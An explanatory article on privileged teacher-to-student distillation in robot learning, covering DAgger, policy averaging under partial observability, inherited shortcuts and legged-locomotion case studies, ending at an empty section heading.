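# Privileged Teacher-to-Student Distillation in Robotics and the Inheritance of Shortcuts

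## What is privileged teacher-to-student distillation?

Privileged teacher-to-student distillation is a method for training robots in simulation. Engineers first train one controller, the teacher, on information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact position of every object in the scene. They then train a second controller, the student, to reproduce the teacher's actions from the real robot's sensors, and only the student is used on the real robot. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, call the method privileged expert distillation and give "Learning by Cheating" and "Teacher to Student Learning" as alternative names. Elsewhere in machine learning, distillation usually means training a small network to copy a larger one. Here the two networks may be the same size, and the important difference is in their inputs.

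*Learning by Cheating* (2019) applies this arrangement to driving. The teacher receives a map of the simulated street showing the lanes, the traffic lights and the true position of every vehicle and pedestrian, including pedestrians a parked van would hide from a camera. The student receives the image from one camera, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". The teacher learns to drive from the map, and the student then learns to imitate the teacher's driving from the image.

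Both drivers are policies, meaning rules (here neural networks) that turn an input into an action. The simulator's state is all the variables that describe the simulated world at one moment, and privileged information is whatever part of that state the deployed robot will lack. The student works under partial observability, meaning that its observations do not determine the true state. A single image does not show how fast the robot is moving, though two images taken a moment apart may. Speed is therefore recoverable information, which the student can infer from its past and present observations. But a pedestrian who has stood behind the van the whole time may leave no trace in any image. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that exact imitation may be impossible if the teacher relies on such a fact.

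### Why engineers split the task in two

An alternative is to train the camera-driven policy directly by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more reward over time. A policy that starts from raw images has to learn to extract the layout of the street from pixels and to choose a manoeuvre at the same time. When the car crashes, the reward is low whether the policy misread the street or chose the wrong manoeuvre.

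The teacher receives the exact state, so it only has to learn how to act, not how to interpret images. Once the teacher is competent, the student no longer depends on a sparse reward. For every image, the student is given the teacher's action as the correct answer, and neural networks learn much more easily from labelled examples than from sparse rewards.

The saving can determine whether training works at all. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained by reinforcement learning on a four-legged robot's body sensors alone did not learn to walk on rough ground in a reasonable time, but it did learn when trained with a privileged teacher.

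Song and colleagues also summarise a theoretical case for giving the learner access to the true state in training. Suppose the last L observations and actions are always enough to determine that state, and the robot has A possible actions. Without access to the state in training, a learner may need a number of trials that grows as A^L, which is 100,000 for ten actions and a five-step history. With access, a known algorithm needs a number that grows only polynomially. The result assumes that the student can recover everything the teacher uses, which is often false in robotics.

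### How one policy copies another

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to copy a teacher. Engineers record the situations the teacher visited and the actions it took, then train the student to predict the action from the observation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this breaks down in tasks that unfold over time. The student's actions determine what it encounters next. In driving, a small steering error can take the car to a part of the road where the teacher never drove. The recordings don't show how to get back, so further errors follow. If the student errs with probability ε on the situations the teacher visited, the expected number of errors over T steps can reach T²ε, which is 40 for an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 200 steps.

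Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The first round is ordinary cloning. Then the student takes control, and the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the student on the whole collection, and repeat. The training data therefore include examples of how to recover from the student's own mistakes.

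Ross and colleagues tested cloning and DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the student never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the teacher always jumped from a good distance away, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do right beside an obstacle.

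DAgger needs a teacher that can choose an action in any situation, however odd. A human would find this labelling tedious, but a simulated teacher with access to the full state can do it at every step, which is a large part of why DAgger suits privileged distillation. Its guarantee replaces T²ε with a term proportional to Tε, as long as the teacher can recover quickly from a student's mistake. Here ε is now the error rate of the best available student on the situations that arise in training. If the camera image does not contain the information the teacher acted on, even the best student has a high error rate, and more rounds of DAgger will not lower it.

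### The two stages, step by step

Each stage trains a network by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from a target. In the first stage of *Learning by Cheating*, the teacher uses the map to predict waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next. Its loss is the absolute distance between these waypoints and the path of a hand-written autopilot, so the teacher is itself trained by behaviour cloning. In the second stage, the student predicts waypoints from the camera image, speed and command, and its loss is the distance between its waypoints and the teacher's. The student trains first on recorded drives and then with DAgger, where the student drives and the teacher supplies the labels.

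Lee and colleagues changed the first stage. Their teacher learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for progress in the commanded direction, and imitates nobody. It receives two groups of inputs:

- measurements available on the real robot, such as joint positions and velocities and the orientation of the body;
- privileged information from the physics engine, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, contact forces, friction, and any external push on the body.

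One part of the teacher network compresses the privileged inputs into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. Another part combines that vector with the robot's own measurements to choose an action.

The student has no terrain data. It receives the current measurements and a history of earlier ones, and outputs an action a and its own version l of the latent vector. The loss is (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)², where ā and l̄ are the teacher's values. The first term trains the student to match the teacher's actions, and the second trains it to infer the terrain from the recent motion of its legs. The hypothesis is that the history of a stumble contains at least part of the information the teacher received directly from the simulator. Here too, the training situations come from the student's own runs, as in DAgger.

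### Where the method came from

The term "privileged information" predates its use in robotics. Vladimir Vapnik proposed the idea in 2006 as "learning using hidden information", and Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed it under its present name. A standard classifier learns from pairs, each made up of an example x and its label y. Vapnik added a third item, x*, which is available only during training. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a program that detects cancer in biopsy images. For past patients, there is also a pathologist's written report, which can help train a classifier that will later have only the image. Unlike a robot, the classifier takes no actions, and an error on one image doesn't affect the next.

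Early work on sequential tasks also used privileged teachers. In Ross and colleagues' *Mario* experiments, the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the student had only features of the screen image. *Learning by Cheating* made the two-stage recipe explicit for city driving in 2019. Lee and colleagues cite it as their inspiration. Their student trained only on rigid ground but walked through mud, snow and running water on real robots. *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation* (Chen, Xu and Agrawal, 2021) applied the recipe to a simulated hand that turns objects with its fingers. The teacher has the velocities of the object and fingertips. One version of the student uses joint positions and the object's pose, and another uses joint positions and a three-dimensional point cloud built from two depth cameras. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler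 divergence, which measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's.

Privileged distillation is now routine for robot hands, but most new work no longer uses it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods for multi-fingered hands, 23 of which distil a privileged teacher into a student. Of the 34 methods from 2025, 22 learn from human demonstrations instead of in simulation. Direct training has also become more practical. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) drops the teacher and trains the camera-driven policy by reinforcement learning from the start. It gives as one reason that a strong teacher does not guarantee an equally capable student.

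### Shortcuts, and three ways a student can go wrong

A student can match its teacher closely in the simulator and still fail on the road, possibly because of a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes changed places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape.

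A test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot expose a rule like that, so a robot's high score in the training simulator is weak evidence about which cues its policy uses. Geirhos and colleagues also note that which rule is the intended one is a human judgement. The same is true for a driving policy.

"Shortcut inheritance", the passing of such a rule from teacher to student, is a description and not an established term in this literature. The nearest wording is probably "shortcut reliance", in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), a study of network traffic in which distilled students relied on a planted cue no more than students trained directly. The description is easy to apply too widely, since many distillation failures involve no shortcut by the teacher.

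An inherited shortcut is a rule that the teacher uses and that depends on a cue the student can also observe. Suppose every car in the training town obeys the traffic lights. The teacher could learn to start moving whenever the car in front does and ignore the light, even though its map shows the light. The student's camera shows the car in front, so the student can learn the same rule. Both would then run a red light if the car in front did.

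Unsupported behaviour is different because the teacher acts correctly, but on information the student lacks. For example, the teacher brakes for a child behind a parked van because its map shows the child, while the student's image shows only the van. In the training data, near-identical images of vans are therefore labelled "brake" in some cases and "drive on" in others, and the student tends to learn something in between, an effect known as policy averaging. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) identifies this mismatch in the standard teachers for CARLA, a driving simulator. It also describes a related mismatch in which the teacher has the exact speed of every other car, and so can complete manoeuvres that would be dangerous for a driver who has to estimate those speeds.

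The student's own shortcut is a cue that the teacher did not use. *GABRIL* (2025) gives the example of a camera inside a car that films both the road and a brake indicator on the dashboard. The teacher brakes because of the traffic light, but the indicator is lit in every braking image, so the student can score well by braking only when the indicator is on. On the road, the indicator stays off until the car brakes, so the student has no cue to start braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this causal misidentification and shows that it can make an imitator with more information perform worse than one with less. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports a similar problem with the car's speed. In the training data, low speed goes together with not accelerating, and cloned drivers that learn this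 association stop too often and have trouble moving again.

These failures can look the same from outside, such as when a car does not brake or does not start. To tell them apart, engineers can first run the teacher in the changed conditions. If the teacher fails on the same cue, the student probably inherited the rule. If the teacher copes, engineers can check whether the student's observations contained the information the teacher acted on. If they did not, the behaviour was unsupported, and a better sensor or a less privileged teacher might help. If they did, the student had the information it needed but relied on something else. The categories can also combine. A student that cannot detect hidden children may learn to brake for every parked van, which is a shortcut of its own, adopted because it could not observe the teacher's real reason for braking.

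## What does a student learn from a teacher that sees more?

When a teacher acts on information the student lacks, the student learns the average of the teacher's actions over all the situations the student cannot tell apart. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this policy-averaging result for tasks with finitely many states and actions, and call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. The average is harmless in some tasks, but in others it does much worse than a simple policy that never had the information.

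### The policy-averaging result

Let s be the state of the world, including everything that has happened so far, and o the student's observation of it. Several states can produce the same o. The teacher's action probabilities can depend on s, while the student's can depend only on o. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the teacher's action.

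Suppose a simulator produces 100 identical images of a parked van, and a child is hidden behind the van in 10 of them. The teacher brakes in those 10 cases and drives on in the other 90. The student must use one braking probability p for all 100 images, so its average loss is −0.1 ln p − 0.9 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.1. The trained student therefore brakes at random for about one van in ten, whether or not there is a child. If it always takes its most probable action, it never brakes.

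The general proof takes the same steps:

1. Group the training states by observation. The student can choose its probabilities for each observation separately, so each group can be minimised on its own.
2. Within a group, the student's probabilities are the same for every state. The group's loss is therefore −Σ q̄(a|o) ln π(a|o), where π is the student's policy and q̄(a|o) is the teacher's average probability of action a over the states that produce o.
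3. By Gibbs' inequality, a sum of this form is smallest when π equals q̄.

So the best imitator outputs the expected teacher action given its observation o. The proof assumes that the student network can represent any rule based on o. This expected action also depends on how often each hidden state occurs in training. If the simulator put a child behind half the vans, the student would brake half the time, even though the teacher had not changed.

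### Poisoned Doors and the lighthouse

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a game called Poisoned Doors. In the four-door version, door 1 gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that is the same in every round. The other three doors open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each round, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give a reward of −2.

The teacher receives the number of the good door and earns 2 every time. Without that number, the best policy is to learn the code and earn 1. Over many rounds the teacher opens doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often. The student imitates the teacher without seeing the number, so instead of learning the code it opens each of them with probability 1/3 and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3 on average.

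With N doors, N − 1 open freely, of which one pays 2 and N − 2 cost 2. The imitator's average is

[2 − 2(N − 2)]/(N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1).

This is 0 for three doors and approaches −2 as the number of doors grows, while the teacher still earns 2 and the best uninformed policy still earns 1.

The student never opens door 1 because the teacher never does. The student learns an average of the teacher's actions, which can include only actions the teacher takes in some state. The best action for a policy without the teacher's extra information may not be among them. For the same reason, the student often doesn't learn to look around before acting.

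Weihs and colleagues also ran the four-door game with a ten-symbol code, which has 59,049 possible values. Pure imitation scored −0.59, close to the predicted −0.67. The difference is probably because they reported the best of ten randomly chosen training settings. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the payoff for entering a wrong code at door 1. Methods that combined imitation and reinforcement learning in a fixed way scored −0.17. Imitating first can make later learning harder, because the student has to unlearn its habit of opening the free doors and then find the code by chance.

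Their second example, the one-dimensional lighthouse, shows how averaging the teacher's actions wastes time. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with positions from −N to N, and the goal is at one end. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight there. The student sees only i cells in each direction. Its best policy is to pick a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn back if the goal is not there. But the teacher's label is "left" in half the training cases and "right" in the other half, so the imitator moves left or right with equal probability at every step until an end comes into view.

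For N = 10 and i = 1, the teacher needs 10 steps. The student's best policy averages 19. The imitator's random walk takes an average of 81 steps to bring an end into view and about 91 in total to reach the goal.

This calculation assumes that the student's past moves carry no information about the goal, for example because the training situations come from the student's own wandering. If they come only from recordings of the teacher, a step to the right always means that the goal is on the right, so a student with memory could learn the shortcut of repeating its last move.

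In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and student could see. Students generally did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. When the teacher saw even slightly farther, they did much worse, although the largest gaps did not always produce the worst students.

### Averaging steering commands

With continuous actions, the average can be an action the teacher never takes. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in its lane. The teacher has a map of the traffic beyond and passes on whichever side is clear, shifting one metre left (−1) or right (+1) equally often. The two cases look identical in the student's camera. If the student shifts by m, its expected squared error is

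½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1.

This is smallest at m = 0, so the best imitator drives straight at the obstacle. The remaining 1 is the variance of the teacher's action, and no choice of m removes it.

Lee and colleagues, for example, trained their walking student with squared error. Switching to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does not necessarily help. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) shows that when both policies output a bell curve with the same fixed spread, the divergence reduces to a weighted squared difference between their centres, plus a constant.

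*Learning by Cheating* used the absolute distance between waypoints instead. In the obstacle example, every m from −1 to 1 then has the same expected loss, so hitting the obstacle is penalized no more than passing it cleanly. If the teacher passed on the left 60% of the time, the best imitator would always go left and would be on the wrong side the other 40% of the time.

A more expressive output, such as separate probabilities for "left" and "right", can keep the student from steering into the obstacle in the middle. But the student still has no information about which side is clear, so it picks the wrong one half the time. If it chooses again at every step, it may also weave between the two.

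### How much of the loss training can remove

A high imitation loss may mean that the student has trained badly or that it lacks information. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, separate the two exactly. They work with language models, but the algebra applies to any student that observes less than its teacher. Let q be the teacher's action probabilities in a given state, q̄ their average over the states that share an observation, and π the student's probabilities. Then

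E[KL(q‖π)] = E[KL(q‖q̄)] + E[KL(q̄‖π)].

This follows from writing ln(q/π) as ln(q/q̄) + ln(q̄/π) and averaging over states and teacher actions. The second logarithm is the same for every state that shares the observation, so averaging replaces q with q̄ in that term.

The last term is the fitting error. Better training can reduce it, and it reaches zero when the student outputs q̄. The other term on the right is a residual that does not contain π, so the student cannot change it. Feng and colleagues show that this residual equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden information, which is how much the action would reveal about that information to someone who already had the student's observation. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls the same quantity the "irreducible mutual information gap".

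If two hidden cases are equally likely and the teacher always takes opposite actions in them, the average of its action probabilities is (½, ½). In either case the teacher gives probability 1 to one action, so its divergence from the average is ln(1/½) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (one bit). A student that outputs (0.9, 0.1) instead of the average has an expected loss of 1.20 nats, of which 0.69 is residual and 0.51 is fitting error.

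Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the same result and add that the averaged policy is at least as random as the teacher's policies are on average. This is why the lighthouse imitator wavers between actions even though its teacher does not.

The residual measures how much information is missing, not how much harm that causes. In four-door Poisoned Doors, it is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If the bad doors gave a reward of 1.9 instead of −2, the residual would be the same, but the imitator would average 1.93, more than the policy that uses the code. For the parked van, the residual is only 0.33 nats, even though the rare case is the one with the child.

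A student can also perform poorly when it isn't missing any information. In the two-dimensional lighthouse, the residual was zero when teacher and student both saw seven cells, so any shortfall came from training. Only 72% of behaviour-cloning runs and 8% of DAgger runs got to within 5% of the best possible result in 300,000 training steps.

### What data, larger networks, DAgger and memory can change

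More data gives the student a better estimate of the average. With a million identical van images instead of 100, the student can estimate more precisely how often the teacher brakes, but it still cannot identify which vans hide a child.

A larger network has the same limit, because it must still give the same output for the same input. Feng and colleagues prove that restricting the student to a smaller family of policies changes how closely it can approach q̄, but not the target itself. In practice, no two camera images are exactly alike, so a large network may memorise the clouds or paving stones that appeared with each child in the training set. This can reduce its training loss below the residual, but not its expected loss on new images.

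DAgger changes which situations the student trains on, and so how heavily each hidden state counts in the average, but the teacher still gives conflicting labels for the same observation. Messikommer and colleagues show this in a maze where the teacher can tell safe path from lava and the student cannot. The teacher took the direct route, and neither behaviour cloning nor DAgger produced a student that could follow it, although a longer way round was available.

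Memory, by contrast, changes the observation. If o includes past images and movements, fewer states share the same o. For a given set of situations, a longer history can lower the residual but cannot raise it. Suppose a floor is equally likely to be slippery or firm, the teacher takes opposite actions in the two cases, and each footstep gives an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. The residual is 0.69 nats with no clue, 0.50 after one footstep and 0.37 after two, and it approaches zero as the number of footsteps grows.

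The residual is zero when the student's input determines the privileged information. *ViCuR* (2026) makes this argument for models that work with images, where the teacher's extra cue describes something already visible in the picture. The student still has to learn to extract the cue, but that is a fitting problem. If a child stays hidden behind the van throughout, a longer recording does not give the student the missing information.

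Sometimes the student has to create the informative history itself. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the student has repeated attempts to find the one correct door among three. A student without memory guesses afresh each time and may keep failing indefinitely. A student that remembers its failures learns to average only over the doors still possible. The residual falls from ln 3 to ln 2 after one wrong door and to zero after two, so the student needs at most three attempts. The training data must include failed attempts, which the teacher never makes. The student must also be able to try again after a mistake, with the correct door unchanged. Poisoned Doors doesn't allow this, because the first wrong door ends the round and the good door moves before the next one.

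### From mismatched actions to lost reward

A standard bound connects the imitation loss to performance. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. If no single reward exceeds r_max in size, and the average KL divergence between teacher and student is at most ε in the situations the teacher visits, then

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2√2 · r_max · √ε / (1 − γ)².

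The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, and it is squared for the same reason that T is squared in the behaviour-cloning bound of Ross and colleagues. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) extends the earlier finite-horizon result to tasks with no fixed end. It also gives an example that matches the bound up to a constant factor, so the squared term is unavoidable in the worst case.

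The bound is useful only when the mismatch is tiny. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the total rewards of any two policies differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if it falls below 200, which requires ε to be less than 0.00005 nats. A student that faces the two-case residual of ln 2 in just one situation in 13,000 exceeds that threshold. Its actual loss may still be small, because the bound is an upper limit and does not depend on which mistakes matter.

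It also compares the student with the teacher, whose performance may be impossible to match without the privileged information. Even an excellent teacher can fail to improve the student. Feng and colleagues construct tasks of T binary choices in which the teacher, which has access to the student's later choices, always succeeds. The teacher's advice at every step, averaged over what the student cannot observe, is identical to what the student was already doing. Perfect distillation therefore leaves the student's success rate at 2^(1−T), or one in 512 for ten choices.

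It is fairer to compare the student with the best policy that has only the student's observations. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives a simple example with two doors, each equally likely to be correct. The reward for choosing the correct door is 2 if it is the left one and 1 if it is the right one, and a wrong choice gets nothing. The imitator picks at random and gets an average reward of 0.75, while always choosing the left door would average 1. Imitation fails here even though the teacher sometimes demonstrates the best action, opening the left door, because the loss counts disagreements with the teacher and ignores how much reward each one loses.

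Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, turn this into a general result, which they call the pitfall of expert policy distillation. Their example has one step, two states and two actions. State 1 always gives an ambiguous observation. State 2 gives a clear observation with probability c and the ambiguous one otherwise. The reward for the right action is 1 in state 1 and a smaller amount r in state 2, and the reward for a wrong action is 0. They choose the state frequencies so that the two states are equally likely after an ambiguous observation.

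For c = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the ambiguous observation occurs two-thirds of the time. The teacher takes a different action in each state, so the imitator picks between the two actions at random and earns (1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.275 on average. The best uninformed policy always takes the correct action for state 1 and earns 0.5 on average. Both policies act correctly after the clear observation, so the imitator's overall loss is ⅔ × (0.5 − 0.275) = 0.15.

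Cai and colleagues prove that the loss is at least (1 − r)(1 − c)/4. This bound holds even with unlimited data, for a broad family of divergences, and for any way of collecting the training situations, including DAgger. It falls to zero as c approaches 1, where the observation reveals the state.

They also identify a condition under which distillation works. The first observation must determine the first state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the current state. The student can then track the state step by step and apply the teacher's policy to it. If each of H steps gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the student misidentifies a state in at most a fraction δ of runs, its total reward is on average at most Hδ below the teacher's. Decodability, the assumption in Song and colleagues' theory that a short history determines the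 state, is a special case of this condition.

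## Which walking behaviours pass from teacher to student?

Walking is the strongest case for privileged distillation because a robot's joint sensors can pick up much of what the simulator gives the teacher directly. Friction, payload and ground contact change how the legs move, so they affect recent joint readings. A student can use these readings to learn the teacher's adjustments, though it usually makes them slightly later. It can learn behaviour that depends on ground the robot has not yet touched only if it has a sensor that can detect that ground before contact.

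### How the legs reveal the ground

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) explain in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation) that a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded movement by an amount that depends on load, friction and motor strength. A history of commands and movements is therefore evidence about all three. Proprioception is a robot's sensing of its own joints and body, and roboticists call a robot that walks by proprioception alone "blind".

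Lee and colleagues measured how much a history of readings helps their blind four-legged robot. Their student receives 100 readings taken 20 milliseconds apart, which cover two seconds. When they pushed the simulated robot sideways with a force of 50 newtons for five seconds, this student strayed 35.5% less from its course than a student with only one reading. The history also helped on steps, especially when the hind legs reached a step the front legs had already climbed. It made little difference on even slopes, probably because a single reading contains the tilt of the body.

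They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the privileged information from the student's internal activity, without changing the student. The reconstruction showed low friction on a wet whiteboard, the weight of an unfamiliar 10 kg load and the drag of dense vegetation. The student had therefore inferred part of what the teacher received from the simulator.

### Three students

Kumar and colleagues built a simpler blind student for a cheaper robot. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) also gave the student a map of the terrain. The designs differ in what the student receives and what it has to reproduce.

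| | Teacher's privileged information | Student's inputs | What the student learns to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Ground height around each foot, contacts, friction, external pushes | Two seconds of joint and body readings | Teacher's actions and latent vector |
| Kumar and colleagues | Mass and its position, motor strength, friction, ground height under the feet | Half a second of joint and body readings, foot contacts and past actions | Teacher's latent vector only |
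| Miki and colleagues | Exact ground heights, contacts, friction, external pushes | Joint and body readings, and ground heights from an imperfect map | Teacher's actions, exact ground heights and the other privileged information |

In the field, Lee and colleagues' student averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss, against 0.20 for a conventional controller, and 0.34 against 0.20 in mud. Two robots used the student controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in exploring underground spaces, and completed four one-hour missions without a controller failure. With a 10 kg load, nearly 23% of the robot's weight and never simulated in training, the student still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm. A student trained to match only the teacher's actions, and not its latent vector, did about as well on slopes and under pushes, but worse on steps.

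Kumar and colleagues' student learns to estimate a latent vector inside the teacher rather than to copy the teacher's actions. In the teacher, an encoder compresses 17 privileged numbers into a latent vector z of eight, and a second network chooses joint positions from z, the current readings and the previous action. The student keeps the second network and replaces the encoder with an "adaptation module", which estimates z from the last half second. The module's loss is ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate. If the estimate is right, the student's action is exactly the teacher's. As in DAgger, the training data come from runs in which the robot acts on the module's own estimates, including its poor early ones.

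In simulation tests where friction, payload and other conditions changed about once a second on average, the teacher succeeded in 76.2% of runs and the student in 73.5%. Without the adaptation module, the success rate was 52.1%. The student recovered most of the benefit of the privileged information, and most of its failures were in tests so hard that the teacher failed nearly as often.

A version that estimated the 17 physical quantities instead of the eight-number summary succeeded in only 56.5% of runs. Different combinations of these quantities can affect the readings in the same way, so they are hard to tell apart. But the student doesn't need to tell them apart if the teacher would act the same way in each case, because the missing detail then adds nothing to the residual.

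On the real robot, the student crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It also crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped around its feet, in 90% of runs. It successfully walked down steps along a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, although the training terrain had no stairs.

Miki and colleagues' student receives ground heights from a map that the robot builds with depth cameras or a laser scanner (lidar). Such maps are often wrong. Snow can leave them empty, tall grass looks like solid ground, and a slipping foot shifts the whole map because the robot misjudges its own position. Training therefore adds errors to the heights. In 60% of episodes the errors are ordinary, in 30% the map has large offsets, and in 10% large noise makes the map useless.

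The student combines the map with its other readings in a belief, an internal estimate of the robot's situation that it updates at every step. The last stage of the calculation is

b = g(b′) + α ⊙ l,

where b is the belief, b′ is a preliminary estimate from memory, proprioception and the map, g is a small network, and l is a list of features from the map. The symbol ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its own weight in α. These weights lie between 0 and 1 and depend on b′, so the network can reduce the map's influence when the legs contradict it. The training loss adds the squared error in the actions to the squared error in a reconstruction of the exact heights and other privileged information.

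A robot controlled by this student walked a 2.2 km mountain loop in Switzerland in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for a person. The robot never fell, and stopped only for a loose shoe and a battery change. In controlled trials it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the success rate of Lee and colleagues' blind student dropped at 20 cm.

### Behaviour that arrives too late

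The difference on steps comes largely from timing. Lee and colleagues' teacher received the height of the ground around each foot, and its reward encouraged it to lift a swinging foot above that ground. Before contact, the blind student's readings are the same for a step as for flat ground, so policy averaging applies and the student cannot lift its foot higher for the step. In one trial with a 16.8 cm step, the front left foot, which normally rises 12.9 cm, hit the step first. On the next swing it rose as high as 22.5 cm. The hind legs also lifted higher once the front legs were on the step. Nobody programmed this reflex. The student learned it by imitating the teacher's foot placement while able to detect a step only by hitting it.

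Miki and colleagues showed the same effect by covering a robot's vision sensors. With the sensors working, the robot climbed two stairs without touching their vertical faces and stepped down softly. With them covered, it hit the first stair, raised its estimate of the ground's height and then climbed. On the way down, its front feet landed hard, but its hind feet landed softly because the student had already inferred the drop. Only the sensor input changed, so this is better evidence of what vision contributes than a comparison between two separately trained controllers.

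A similar delay occurs when the surface becomes slippery. When Kumar and colleagues ran the robot over the oily sheet, the slip disturbed its gait before the estimated latent vector changed. The robot then recovered a regular gait with higher motor torques. The module updates its estimate only ten times a second, but this was fast enough for a slip. Larger disturbances, such as a sudden drop on stairs or rocks obstructing several legs at once, sometimes made the robot fail.

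The delay can also come after a hazard has passed. In Lee and colleagues' whiteboard test, the reconstructed friction fell as soon as the first foot slipped, but rose again only about two seconds after the robot had returned to normal ground. The student's memory is also two seconds long, so the estimate probably stayed low until the slip was no longer in memory.

A map removes the delay only when it is accurate. Miki and colleagues tested two cases in which the map was wrong and the robot corrected it using feedback from its legs. In the first, the sensors registered a foam block as solid, so the robot prepared to step onto it. When the foam gave way under its foot, the robot lowered its estimate of the block's height and kept it low after lifting the foot. In the second, the sensors missed a block of clear acrylic, and the robot walked as if the ground were flat until it struck the block.

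At a narrow cliff or a stepping stone, that correction may come too late. The edge hides the ground beyond it, the student acts as if the surface continues, and Miki and colleagues warn that the robot might step off and fall. Lee and colleagues likewise state that their blind robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to. Distillation may not have caused this second problem. The blind student's teacher received heights only on a 10 cm circle around each foot and trained on hills, steps and stairs, so it may not have learned to stop at a cliff either.

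### Is the student more cautious than its teacher?

Lee and colleagues call their robot's gait "fairly conservative" because it has to feel its way over the ground. They don't compare it with the teacher's gait, so the description doesn't show whether distillation made the robot cautious. Miki and colleagues found that the blind student reached only 0.6 metres per second on flat ground, half the speed of the student with a map, and turned at 0.6 radians per second, a fifth of that student's rate. But the blind student's teacher earned no extra reward for exceeding either speed, so the reward may explain the student's low speeds just as well as blindness does.

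In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the distilled student was less cautious than a policy trained by reinforcement learning to cope with the whole range of conditions without any estimate of which ones applied. That policy, the one described as "very conservative", succeeded in 62.4% of runs. The student could adjust to each condition and succeeded more often.

Some caution probably passes from teacher to student. Miki and colleagues' robot hesitated to walk forward when it faced steps higher than 32 cm, which are at or beyond its physical limits. The student was trained only to match the teacher's actions and estimate the privileged information, with no penalty for falls or effort. The teacher's reward did include such penalties, so it is the likely source of the hesitation. The student could reproduce the hesitation because the map showed the height of the step.

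### From four legs to two

These three designs date from 2020 to 2022, and later work has extended them to two-legged robots. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) applied Miki and colleagues' belief encoder to a biped. In *Learn to Teach* (2024), Wu, Zhao and colleagues trained teacher and student together and applied the method to the biped Cassie.

In *Learn to Teach*, only the teacher acts in the simulator. The student trains on the teacher's stored experience, with noise added to the observations, which avoids a second round of simulation. Wu and colleagues report that their students performed about as well as those from conventional two-stage training. However, their students mainly had to cope with noisy state measurements. This is easier than placing a foot on unseen ground, because measurement errors can be small enough to leave the teacher's action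 almost unchanged.

Training only on the teacher's experience also brings back the weakness of behaviour cloning, which is that students reach states the teacher's runs did not cover. *SleepWalking* (2026), a paper on blind walking, still lists this as a problem. It also describes a controller that has separate behaviours for stairs and ordinary ground and needs someone to specify the terrain, whereas Lee and colleagues' student had to infer the terrain from its own history.

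Other recent work lets two-legged robots see the ground. *No More Blind Spots* (2025), on vision-based bipedal walking, cites a vision-assisted teacher-student method for bipeds and another method that trains teacher and student concurrently. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) cites a 2025 humanoid controller that reconstructs terrain from depth images alone. A camera lets the robot anticipate the ground ahead, but the student now also has to infer the state of its body and surroundings from images.

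### When reinforcement learning does better

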